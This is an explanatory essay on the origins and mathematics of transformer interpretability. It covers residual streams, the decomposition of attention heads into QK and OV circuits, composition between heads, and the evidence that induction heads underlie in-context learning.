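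The idea of separate paths also has problems. The 2⁵⁴ paths share 54 blocks, and each block lies on half of them, so the paths are far from independent. A nonlinear block also doesn't process each incoming path separately. Suppose f₂(x) = max(0, x − 1), and two paths each deliver the number 1. Processed separately, each would produce 0, but the block receives their sum, 2, and produces 1. That output depends on both inputs together and can't be divided between the two paths. The eight-term expansion above worked only because the toy blocks were linear.

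This objection is weaker against the gradient measurements. Once a forward pass has fixed the values in the network, the gradient calculation is a product of matrices, one per block, each of the form (I + J), where I is the identity matrix and J describes how that block responds to small changes. For n blocks, this product expands exactly into 2ⁿ terms. The claim that short paths dominate training is therefore better supported than the idea that the network averages the outputs of many small networks.

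The deletion results also have a simpler explanation. If every block makes only a small change to the sum, then removing a block or swapping two will do little harm, however many paths there are. Kaiming He and colleagues reported in 2015 that the learned functions generally had small outputs. This explanation is close to the view that successive layers refine a single estimate.

*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) accepted the ensemble as a powerful model of ResNets but described it as dynamic. It argued that the network's effective capacity changes, mostly through a scaling factor in batch normalisation, which would make very deep networks easy to train while keeping the advantages of depth. On this account, the original picture of a fixed collection of shallow networks is too simple.

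Veit and colleagues rewrote a trained network's computation as contributions travelling along skip connections, and used the result to predict what deletions would do. This is a precedent for treating a residual network as a set of paths, whether or not "ensemble" is the right word for it. Elhage and colleagues later expanded small transformers into paths too. But Veit and colleagues counted and measured paths in bulk, and did not ask what information any particular block sent to another.

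### Earlier residual streams

The phrase "residual stream" dates from the same period. Targ, Almeida and Lyman (2016), in *Resnet in Resnet*, ran two streams through an image network in parallel. The residual stream r had skip connections and the transient stream t did not:

r_{l+1} = σ(conv(r_l) + conv(t_l) + r_l)

t_{l+1} = σ(conv(r_l) + conv(t_l))

Here conv is a convolution, a linear map that applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each convolution has its own weights. σ is batch normalisation followed by a ReLU. Since σ acts on the whole of r at every step, this residual stream isn't a plain sum.

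Targ and colleagues added the transient stream to address a drawback they saw in ordinary ResNets. Features from early layers accumulate in the sum even when later layers don't need them, and to remove one, a block has to learn to write its exact negative, which they expected to be difficult. Elhage and colleagues later found hints that some neurons in transformers remove information this way. Targ and colleagues had seen the need for something like memory management, but they treated it as a flaw that a different architecture should avoid.

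Pohlen, Hermans and colleagues (2016), in *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes*, came closer to the later meaning. Their network labelled every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian and so on, which requires both a broad view of the scene and precise edges. One stream, y, repeatedly shrank and enlarged the image to recognise objects. The other, z, stayed at full resolution to keep track of where the edges were:

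z_n = z_{n−1} + H(y_{n−1}, z_{n−1})

y_n = G(y_{n−1}, z_{n−1})

Pohlen and colleagues called z the residual stream and described it as the result of "adding successive residuals". They wrote that it let low-level features "propagate effortlessly through the network". So by November 2016 the term already referred to a purely additive path that carries information past intermediate layers. But they were designing a new network, and did not use the stream to work out what a trained network had learned. Layers could also communicate through y, which passed from layer to layer as well.

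Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) use the language of reading and writing in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. They describe an ordinary network as an algorithm with a state, where each layer "reads the state from its preceding layer and writes to the subsequent layer". They say ResNets preserve information explicitly by adding to this state. In their own design, DenseNet, any later layer in the same block can read everything in what they call the "global state".

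This is very like the 2021 description, except that each DenseNet layer appends its output to a list instead of adding it to a sum, and the next layer receives the whole list. If the list starts with 16 channels and each layer contributes 12, the tenth layer reads 16 + 9 × 12 = 124 channels. Huang and colleagues chose this design partly because they thought summation "may impede the information flow". Outputs in the list never overlap, so layers don't have to share space or erase anything. Each layer also has its own weights for every earlier output, whereas in a transformer one has to calculate the corresponding connection by multiplying the later layer's W_I by the earlier layer's W_O.

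Others had also used the sum to explain a trained network before Elhage and colleagues did. *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics* (January 2021) treated a ResNet as a system changing over time and followed the output of each layer. It concluded that the classification depends on the sum of all the layers' outputs, so layers can affect the result even while their outputs are still changing.

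### Blackboards and workspaces

The idea of specialized components communicating through a shared store is much older than deep learning. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, consisted of separate programs called knowledge sources. One might propose syllables, another words, and another phrases. They communicated only through a shared data structure, the blackboard. Each program monitored it for hypotheses it could use and posted its own there.

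Like transformer layers, the knowledge sources had no direct connections to one another, and what one of them posted remained available until something changed it. But a blackboard stores messages as separate entries, which programs find by label. When two layers write to a residual stream, the result is one vector in which neither message is directly visible, and a layer recovers a message by multiplying the stream by a matrix. Hearsay-II also had a scheduler that decided which program to run next, while transformer layers run in a fixed order.

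Global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s, has a similar structure. Many unconscious processes compete for a workspace of limited capacity, and the winner's message goes out to all the others. The residual stream also has limited bandwidth, but transformer layers don't compete to write to it. Every layer writes to the stream on every pass, and each later layer picks up only the directions its weights select. Information can therefore pass between two layers without the others picking it up, which is nearly the opposite of a broadcast.

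These are precedents for the general idea of a channel, but not for how the residual stream works, since neither adds vectors or reads them with linear maps. A blackboard system also has no equivalent of virtual weights or of rotating the stream.

### What the 2021 framing added

By the end of 2016, the sum, the name "residual stream", the language of reading and writing, and the analysis by paths had all appeared in print, though in different papers. Elhage and colleagues combined them and added something that depended on the transformer's layers reading the stream linearly.

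*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* calls a completely linear residual stream "very unusual", and the two ResNet papers apply a nonlinear function in two different places. In the 2015 version, each block starts with a linear map, but a ReLU has already altered the sum it reads. In the 2016 version, the sum is unaltered, but each block applies a ReLU to it before using any weights. Suppose an entry starts at 0, block 1 adds 3 to it, and block 2 adds −5. Ignoring batch normalisation, block 3 receives max(0, −2) = 0, whereas without block 2 it would have received 3. How much of block 1's output reaches block 3 depends on what else is in the stream, so no fixed number can describe the connection between them.

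A transformer layer multiplies by its weights first. If block 1 adds 3 to an entry, block 2 adds −5, and the layer's weight for that entry is 2, the layer gets 2 × 3 + 2 × (−5) = 6 − 10. Block 1 contributes 6 whatever block 2 adds. Layer normalisation makes this slightly inexact, but the order of operations still matters. The original 2017 transformer normalised the sum after every addition. GPT-2 moved the normalisation to the input of each step, much as He and colleagues had moved the ReLU.

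Virtual weights, free rotation of the residual stream and its division into subspaces all depend on layers reading from and writing to the stream linearly. The ResNet papers and Veit and colleagues did not derive these properties, which would have held only approximately in their architectures.

*Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) later applied the framing to an image network, the kind of network it came from, and described how the stream could help the network recognise a feature at different sizes. One can treat ResNet18's stream as a channel, but the exact algebra of virtual weights doesn't carry over because the network applies a ReLU after each addition.

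## How are attention heads taken apart into circuits, and how much of the algebra was new?

Attention heads read from the residual stream and write to it linearly, so their matrices multiply together as they do in virtual weights. Elhage and colleagues used this to turn a head's weights into two tables of tokens. They worked mostly with small models that had attention layers but no MLPs, typically with 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

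### Two products in every head

The usual description of an attention layer joins the heads together at the end. The layer places their results r₁, r₂ and so on end to end in one long vector and multiplies it by one wide output matrix. If we cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, the multiplication becomes a sum:

[W_O¹ W_O² …] · [r₁; r₂; …] = W_O¹ r₁ + W_O² r₂ + …

The heads in a layer therefore work independently, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream. Programmers prefer the joined version because computers handle one large multiplication more efficiently than many small ones.

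Now take a single head. Let A_ij be the attention weight that position i gives to position j. Once these weights are fixed, the rest of the head's calculation is linear, so W_O can move inside the weighted average of the values:

h(x)_i = A_i1 W_O W_V x₁ + A_i2 W_O W_V x₂ + …

For all positions at once, Elhage and colleagues write

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The symbol ⊗ denotes a tensor product. Here it means that A mixes vectors across positions while W_O W_V transforms the vector at each position, and the two operations can be applied in either order.

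The attention weights simplify too. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is

(W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

so, leaving out the scaling and the rule that hides later tokens, A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x). A head has four matrices, but only two products affect what it does: W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. In these models each product is a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64, because everything the head handles passes through vectors of 64 numbers.

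In a one-layer model, the head's input comes directly from the embedding and its output goes directly to the unembedding. Multiplying those in as well gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

QK circuit: W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

OV circuit: W_U W_OV W_E

Each entry in the QK table is the attention score between a current token and an earlier one. Each entry in the OV table is how much full attention to one token adds to another token's logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

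To justify reading the tables separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice. They record every attention pattern in the first run and reuse those patterns in the second instead of computing new ones. The logits in the second run are then a linear function of the tokens.

### Paths through one layer

The whole one-layer model is a product of three steps: embed, apply the attention layer, unembed. Its middle step is "keep x and add the output of each head", so the product expands into a sum:

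logits = [Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)] t

Here t is the list of input tokens and Id is the identity, which moves nothing between positions. The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, the only path in a model with no layers. Each other term is a path through one head.

Suppose a model with one head is given the text "keep wolves at". When the current token is "at", the QK table gives "keep" a score of 2.08 and "wolves" and "at" scores of 0. Raising e to these powers gives 8, 1 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the OV table, "keep" adds 5 each to the logits of "bay" and "mind", and the other two words add nothing. The head therefore adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to both logits.

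Ignoring all other tokens, suppose the direct path from "at" gives "the" a logit of 3, "bay" 0 and "mind" −2. Without the head, the model would give "the" a probability of 95 per cent and "bay" 5 per cent. With the head, the logits are 3, 4 and 2, and the probability of "bay" rises to 67 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues call a pattern like "keep … at bay" a skip-trigram, because it involves three tokens with a gap after the first. They found many by looking for large entries in the tables of trained models. After "Israel", one head made "K" more likely to continue with "nes", as in "Knesset". Other heads dealt with quirks of the vocabulary, such as "Ralph", which is a single token with a space before it but splits into "R" and "alph" after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attended from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

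The toy head has also raised the probability of "mind" from under 1 per cent to 9 per cent, although "keep … at mind" isn't an English phrase. Its effect is the product of two numbers, how strongly "at" attends to "keep" and how much "keep" promotes "mind". If a head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", all four numbers are positive, so it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The direct path can partly offset this by making "mind" less likely after "at" in general, and other heads may also compensate. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in their one-layer models and called them bugs. They didn't measure how much the errors reduced accuracy.

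The tables have limits as explanations. An entry of zero may only mean that another head already produces the effect, and QK scores for different current tokens aren't on a common scale. The tables also have billions of entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database, where we know what a query does but can't hold the contents in our heads.

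### A test for copying

The one-layer heads did a lot of copying, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect this without reading the tables by hand. If multiplying a vector v by a matrix M gives λv, then v is an eigenvector of M and λ is its eigenvalue. For an OV table, v represents a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In one trained model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough for them to count as copying heads, which agreed with a manual inspection of the tables.

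Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying, however. Suppose there are only two tokens. Attending to the first adds 5 to its own logit and 2 to the second token's. Attending to the second adds −4 to the first token's logit and −1 to its own:

M = [5, −4; 2, −1]

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, both positive, yet attending to the second token makes that token less likely. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here 5 − 1 = 4, so the test detects copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this. They also examined the diagonal directly and counted how often a token raised its own logit more than any other token's, and these measures gave similar results. It is also hard to decide what should count as copying, because some heads in slightly larger models copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of a particular token.

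### What a second layer adds

If second-layer heads ignored everything that first-layer heads wrote, a two-layer model would just have more skip-trigrams. The extra power comes from composition, in which one head uses another's output. Let e be the embedding at a position and a the vector that a first-layer head has added there. The attention score between positions i and j in the second layer is then

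(e_i + a_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + a_j) = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + a_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK a_j + a_iᵀ W_QK a_j

The first term is the same kind of token-to-token score as in a one-layer model. In the second, the earlier head has changed the query, which is called Q-composition. In the third, it has changed the key, which is called K-composition. The last term involves both. The head that found "Quill" in the toy model used K-composition, because its keys contained information that a first-layer head had moved there.

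In V-composition, the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's value, so the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved. This doesn't affect where the later head attends. The two heads act as one, with attention pattern A²A¹ and output matrix W_OV² W_OV¹, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its 144 ordinary heads can form 9,504 virtual heads from pairs in different layers.

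Virtual heads mattered little in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied. They ran the model repeatedly with its attention patterns frozen. The first run removed the heads' contributions from the stream, leaving only the direct path. The second restored what each head would have written if it had read only embeddings. The third also let information pass through two heads in succession, which improved the model's predictions only slightly. Because the attention patterns stayed fixed, the test did not measure the effects of Q- or K-composition.

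Their other evidence, a diagram of composition between heads, needed a correction. The original version showed K-composition between the second-layer heads and just one first-layer head, and no other significant composition. The software had mistakenly changed the order in which it multiplied matrices, a shortcut that preserves eigenvalues but not the measure of matrix size used for the diagram. The corrected version still showed strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attended to the last several tokens.

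### Who had already done the algebra?

The closest precedent for path expansion appeared nine months earlier. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, merged each head's value and output matrices into a single matrix W and wrote the output of a whole attention network as

output = Σ_paths (P_L … P₁) X (W₁ … W_L) + a constant term

P is an attention pattern, X holds the input vectors with one row per token, and a path chooses one head in each layer. Setting both P and W to the identity lets a path bypass a layer, which allows for skip connections. A path through two heads is what Elhage and colleagues later called a virtual attention head.

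Dong and colleagues asked why stacking attention layers works, given that attention averages vectors from different positions, which tends to make them more alike. They proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, the vectors at all positions in a network without skip connections or MLPs converge towards the same value extremely quickly as layers are added. In experiments, removing the skip connections from BERT and two related models had this effect.

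They also used the expansion to examine trained models, much as Veit and colleagues had done with ResNets. In one experiment, a model with six layers of two heads each memorised random labels for 500 sentences. The model has 3⁶ = 729 paths, 12 of which pass through exactly one head. Single-head paths alone labelled over 80 per cent of tokens correctly, while long paths did little better than guessing. This fits the small role of virtual heads in the two-layer model, although a long path that usefully corrects the others would also do badly when run without them.

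So path expansion has a precedent, both for the operation itself and for how it is used. But Dong and colleagues were already looking inside trained transformers to explain how they work, so their paper counts as interpretability under the broad definition. The precedent therefore shifts credit within the field rather than showing that the idea came from outside it.

The merged query-key matrix is older still. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, studied the product of the query and key matrices in BERT and explained why comparing the separate matrices would be misleading. If one head's queries and keys are both rotated versions of another's, the two heads have different matrices but the same product, so they give identical attention scores. Cordonnier and colleagues found that heads in the same layer overlapped heavily, so that a third of the available dimensions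 captured nearly all of their combined query-key product. They used this overlap to design attention layers with fewer parameters, whereas Elhage and colleagues used the same product to see which tokens a head matches.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, merged the other pair of matrices. They rewrote a head's output as a weighted sum of transformed vectors,

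y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Apart from the constant b_V and the convention of writing vectors as rows, this is h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V)x. Kobayashi and colleagues were also doing interpretability. Earlier studies had measured a word's importance by its attention weight α, but a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.2.

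This solved a puzzle about BERT, whose heads give a lot of attention to [SEP], a marker that separates passages of text. Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that heads attend to the marker when they have no useful function to perform. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors for [SEP] were short where the attention weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so [SEP] contributed little to the heads' output. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Their measure gives the size of what a head moves but not its effect on particular predictions, which the OV table adds.

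Some precedents are looser. *On the Relationship Between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (2020), by the three researchers who wrote the query-key paper, proved that an attention layer with enough heads can represent any convolutional layer. In the proof, each head attends to one fixed offset, such as the pixel to the left. A previous-token head is the equivalent in text. Elhage and colleagues also point to a paper by Shazeer and colleagues that described multi-headed attention with einsums, a notation for multiplying and summing over labelled axes. Einsums are another way to write the tensor structure, so that paper is a precedent for the notation.

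Reading a product of two embedding matrices as word statistics predates the work of Elhage and colleagues. They compare the direct path, W_U W_E, with a 2014 result by Levy and Goldberg, who showed that many early word embeddings amount to a factorised table of log-likelihoods. Skip-trigrams resemble the trigger pairs of 1990s speech recognition, in which one word anywhere in the preceding text raises the probability of another, as "loan" might for "bank". But a skip-trigram also depends on the current word. Designers deliberately built trigger pairs into their models, whereas Elhage and colleagues found skip-trigrams in trained weights.

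The classification into Q-, K- and V-composition has no known precedent, and of all the algebra it has the best claim to be new in 2021. Dong and colleagues came nearest. Their product of W matrices covers V-composition, and they noted that paths can interact because the attention patterns all depend on the input. But they treated each attention pattern P as a single object and did not ask whether an earlier head had changed its queries or keys. Without that step, their expansion can't describe an induction head, which depends on K-composition. However, not finding an earlier source is weaker evidence than finding one, as Cormack's literature search showed, and adding that step takes little work once someone has written down W_QK and the residual sum.

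### What earlier studies of heads had found

Researchers described individual heads for several years before anyone wrote out their circuits. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) sorted the attention patterns of BERT's 144 heads into five types. These included a diagonal stripe, produced by heads that attend to the previous or following token, and a vertical stripe, produced by heads that attend to special markers such as [SEP]. Jesse Vig had described similar patterns in a 2018 blog post, so previous-token heads were known well before they became part of the explanation of induction heads.

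Kovaleva and colleagues thought these heads were relatively uninformative. They expected linguistically interesting behaviour from the patterns that varied with the input, which made up 32 to 61 per cent of the total, depending on the task. A diagonal stripe looks trivial on its own. The head's importance becomes clear only when a later head uses the information it has moved, and the first head's attention map can't show that.

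They also found two heads that gave high weights to words shared by two sentences. Models relied on these heads when trained to judge whether sentences had similar meanings or whether one followed from the other. Matching repeated words is one of the two steps in an induction head, but these heads compared sentences and did not predict what came next.

Several groups tested heads by removing or disabling them. According to Kovaleva and colleagues, Voita and colleagues found in 2019 that only a small subset of heads mattered in a translation model, and that these had interpretable linguistic functions. Michel and colleagues showed the same year that some layers could work with a single head. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT by making them attend equally to every token, which in later terminology removes a head's QK circuit but leaves its OV circuit running. Disabling a single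 head could improve accuracy, by up to 1.2 percentage points on one task, and disabling the entire first layer improved accuracy on another by 3.2 points.

Disabling a head can also correct a plausible reading of its attention map. Two heads in BERT seemed to link words with related roles in a sentence, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks, so the models didn't appear to depend on the relationships the heads had seemed to represent. Elhage and colleagues say their work differs from this earlier research mainly in its goal, which was to account for the computation from input tokens to output logits.

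### From toy models to larger ones

The best-known circuit of heads from 2022 completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it in GPT-2 small and assigned roles to 26 heads. The composition terms describe its final steps well. The heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the layer-9 head away from "John" by Q-composition, and that head's OV circuit copies "Mary". According to a follow-up note to Elhage and colleagues' paper, this analysis covers only a narrow range of text.

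MLPs are a bigger obstacle because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and their nonlinear functions prevent the paths through them from being multiplied out. Many heads also read what MLPs have written, so token-by-token tables account for less than the remaining third of the parameters.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a circuit-tracing method for larger models. It replaces the MLPs with a more readable approximation and freezes the attention patterns, as in the two-run thought experiment. The method can trace the information heads move between positions, but the original version did not explain why the heads attended where they did. Later that year the researchers extended it by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. This is the same expansion as the four-term score above,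 with learned features in place of tokens and head outputs.

Other work still starts from the weights alone. For example, Wang's 2026 map of writer-reader connections is a larger version of the 2021 composition diagram.

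## How does an induction head work, and what is the evidence for it?

"Ada Quill thanked Ada" has the pattern A B C A, and an induction head completes it with B. It finds B using information that a previous-token head in an earlier layer wrote to B's position.

### The circuit in numbers

Suppose the residual stream has six entries at each position. The first three show which token is there (Ada, Quill or thanked), and the last three stay empty until a head writes to them. The text begins with a start marker, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues, and here the marker's vector is all zeros. The previous-token head copies the first three entries from the previous position into the last three entries of the current one.

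| Token | After the embedding | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| start marker | (0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) |
| Ada | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) |
| Quill | (0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0; 1, 0, 0) |
| thanked | (0, 0, 1; 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 0) |
| Ada | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1) |

The vector at "Quill" now shows that "Ada" came before it. At the final "Ada", the induction head multiplies the first three entries by 6 to get the query (6, 0, 0). Its keys are the last three entries at each position. Without the usual scaling, the scores for the five positions are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0. Since e⁶ is about 403, "Quill" gets 403/407 of the attention, or 99 per cent. The OV circuit then reads the first three entries at that position and adds 5 times the attention weight to the logit of the token those entries represent. The logit for "Quill" rises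 by 4.95, which is the rise of about 5 in the original toy model.

These weights are not specific to Ada and Quill, so they would also complete "thanked Ada Quill thanked" with "Ada". Each skip-trigram, by contrast, needs its own entries in the QK and OV tables.

If the current token hasn't occurred before, every score in the toy head is zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly and slightly promotes every token so far. Elhage and colleagues found that trained heads avoid this by attending to the start marker and doing nothing.

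### Shifted keys and the need for two layers

The toy head's score came from K-composition, the term e_iᵀ W_QK a_j in a second-layer attention score, where a_j is what the first layer wrote at position j. A previous-token head writes a_j = W_OV e_{j−1}, so the term becomes

score = e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV e_{j−1}

It compares the current token with the one just before position j. The token at j itself doesn't appear in it.

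Elhage and colleagues write this term for all positions at once as

Id ⊗ A^{h−1} ⊗ W

The first factor describes how information on the query side has moved between positions. Here it is the identity, because the query uses the current token at its own position. The second factor, A^{h−1}, does the same for the key side. It is the attention pattern of the previous-token head (h−1 is a label meaning "one token back", not a power), and it shifts every key forward by one position. W, which equals W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E, is a table that scores pairs of tokens, and its W_OV belongs to the previous-token head. In the toy model, W is 6 where a token is paired with itself and 0 elsewhere.

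A one-layer model can't do this. A head computes each attention score from the vectors at two positions, and before any head has written to the stream, the vector at "Quill" holds only that token and perhaps its position. Apart from effects of position, the final "Ada" would therefore give "Quill" the same score in "Ada Quill thanked Ada" as in "Ada thanked Quill Ada". A second head in the same layer doesn't help, because all heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it.

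An induction head can also work another way in models that add position embeddings to the residual stream. The earlier head attends from the final "Ada" to the first one and copies its position, 1. The induction head's query turns this into position 2, and the head attends there, to "Quill". This uses Q-composition and still takes two layers. Anthropic researchers saw evidence of this method in GPT-2. Their own models couldn't use it because the researchers kept position information out of the stream. Wang found links in GPT-2 small between previous-token heads and the keys of induction heads, so GPT-2 may well use both methods.

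Trained heads can also match more than one token. A term of the form A^{h−1} ⊗ A^{h−2} ⊗ W compares the token before the current one with the token two places before position j. Combined with the basic term, it lets a head attend more to positions where the two preceding tokens match the previous and current tokens.

### Tests on two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues tested the theory on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary text statistics don't help predict random tokens, so a head that only copies plausible words should fail. The second-layer heads attended from each token to the one that had followed its earlier copy.

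They then checked the weights. If the theory is right, W should match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit should copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When they plotted the heads by these two measures, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both were positive.

They raised the objection that this might be circular, because they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition and were now examining the K-composition term. They answered that a large term need not be positive. A later correction to their composition diagram complicates this a little. Because of a software bug, they had measured how far a head's queries used the same subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, which is just what an induction head needs. The selection was therefore closer to the test than they had intended. But that measure also ignores sign, and a head that avoided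 repetition could have scored just as high, so their answer still holds.

A replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much of the heads' effect the theory explains. It was published in the comments accompanying *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Redwood trained its own two-layer models and replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised versions. For the first head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65 per cent, and adding two-token matches raised this to about 75 per cent. The simple rule therefore explains most of what an induction head does, but about a quarter of the head's effect remained unexplained even after two-token matches were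 added.

### An abrupt change early in training

The weights of larger models are much harder to read, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logits of the tokens it attends to (copying). Heads meet these conditions to varying degrees. The definition doesn't require a previous-token head, so a head that uses position embeddings instead also qualifies.

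They hypothesized that such heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's improvement at prediction from material in its prompt. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If it falls from 3.0 to 2.6 nats between those two points, the difference is 0.4, and the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

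Olsson and colleagues tracked this score in 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters, using model snapshots saved during training. In models with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed roughly constant. They place this phase change at about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in their small models. In the same window, heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared and the loss curve had a visible bump. The one-layer model showed none of these changes.

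Individual predictions changed as one would expect. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Durs" with "leys" when the name had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One wouldn't expect that second result from a general improvement in language modelling.

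We can't tell from the timing alone whether induction heads cause the improvement. Models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together. Olsson and colleagues also had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each larger model, so changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous. Small models trained on a different set of texts gave the same result. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that explained it, although the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

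It is also odd that the final score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted better throughout, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. The score therefore leaves out much of what large models learn from a prompt.

### Changing the architecture and removing heads

If the need for a second layer is what prevents one-layer models from improving, a small change to the keys should fix it. Olsson and colleagues trained models with "smeared" keys, in which each head mixes the key at position j with the one before it:

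k_j′ = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_{j−1}

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With s near 0, the key at "Quill" is the key for "Ada", and one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the theory predicted the result of an intervention. It doesn't rule out other mechanisms that also benefit from information about the previous token.

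They also removed heads one at a time from trained models and measured the score again, more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually raised the score. Some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the prompt, so a model benefits more from the prompt when its general knowledge is damaged.

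There were no such tests on the larger models. The number of heads grows with the size of the model, and so does the cost of each run, so a full set of removals costs about 10,000 times as much for a model with 1,000 times as many parameters. Even in small models with MLPs the results are harder to interpret, because removing a head can disrupt an MLP that relied on it. Olsson and colleagues summarised the strength of their evidence as follows:

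| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They account for some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models came partly from examples. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended from a sentence in one language to the next word of its translation in another. A second head was tested on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. From the colon, this head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, compared with the roughly 25 per cent they would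 have received if attention were spread evenly over the lines.

These heads follow a looser rule, in which the earlier tokens only have to be similar to the current ones. The examples show that a single head can do both literal and abstract matching, but not how much of the model's in-context learning depends on it.

### Few-shot learning and function vectors

"In-context learning" more often means few-shot learning, in which a model sees several examples of a task in its prompt and then does the task on a new case. Olsson and colleagues knew of this usage but chose the loss measure because it was more general. Later work found that this choice made a large difference.

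*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), by Todd and colleagues, offered the rival explanation. They took many prompts listing pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", averaged the outputs of certain heads over these prompts, and summed the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's residual stream on an unrelated prompt makes the model produce antonyms. In GPT-J, some of these heads were induction heads. Others attended to the example answers in a similar way but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

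Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. To get its function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much this helped the model find the right answer.

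In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function-vector scores. In the remaining five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But in most models, the leading function-vector heads were still at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore removes some function-vector heads too, which could explain why doing so hurt few-shot learning in earlier studies.

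To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared any that were also in the top 2 per cent for function vectors, and vice versa. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had similar effects, so the result also depends on model size. Yin and Steinhardt note that earlier work on induction heads, including Singh and colleagues' 2024 study of how these heads form, concentrated on small models.

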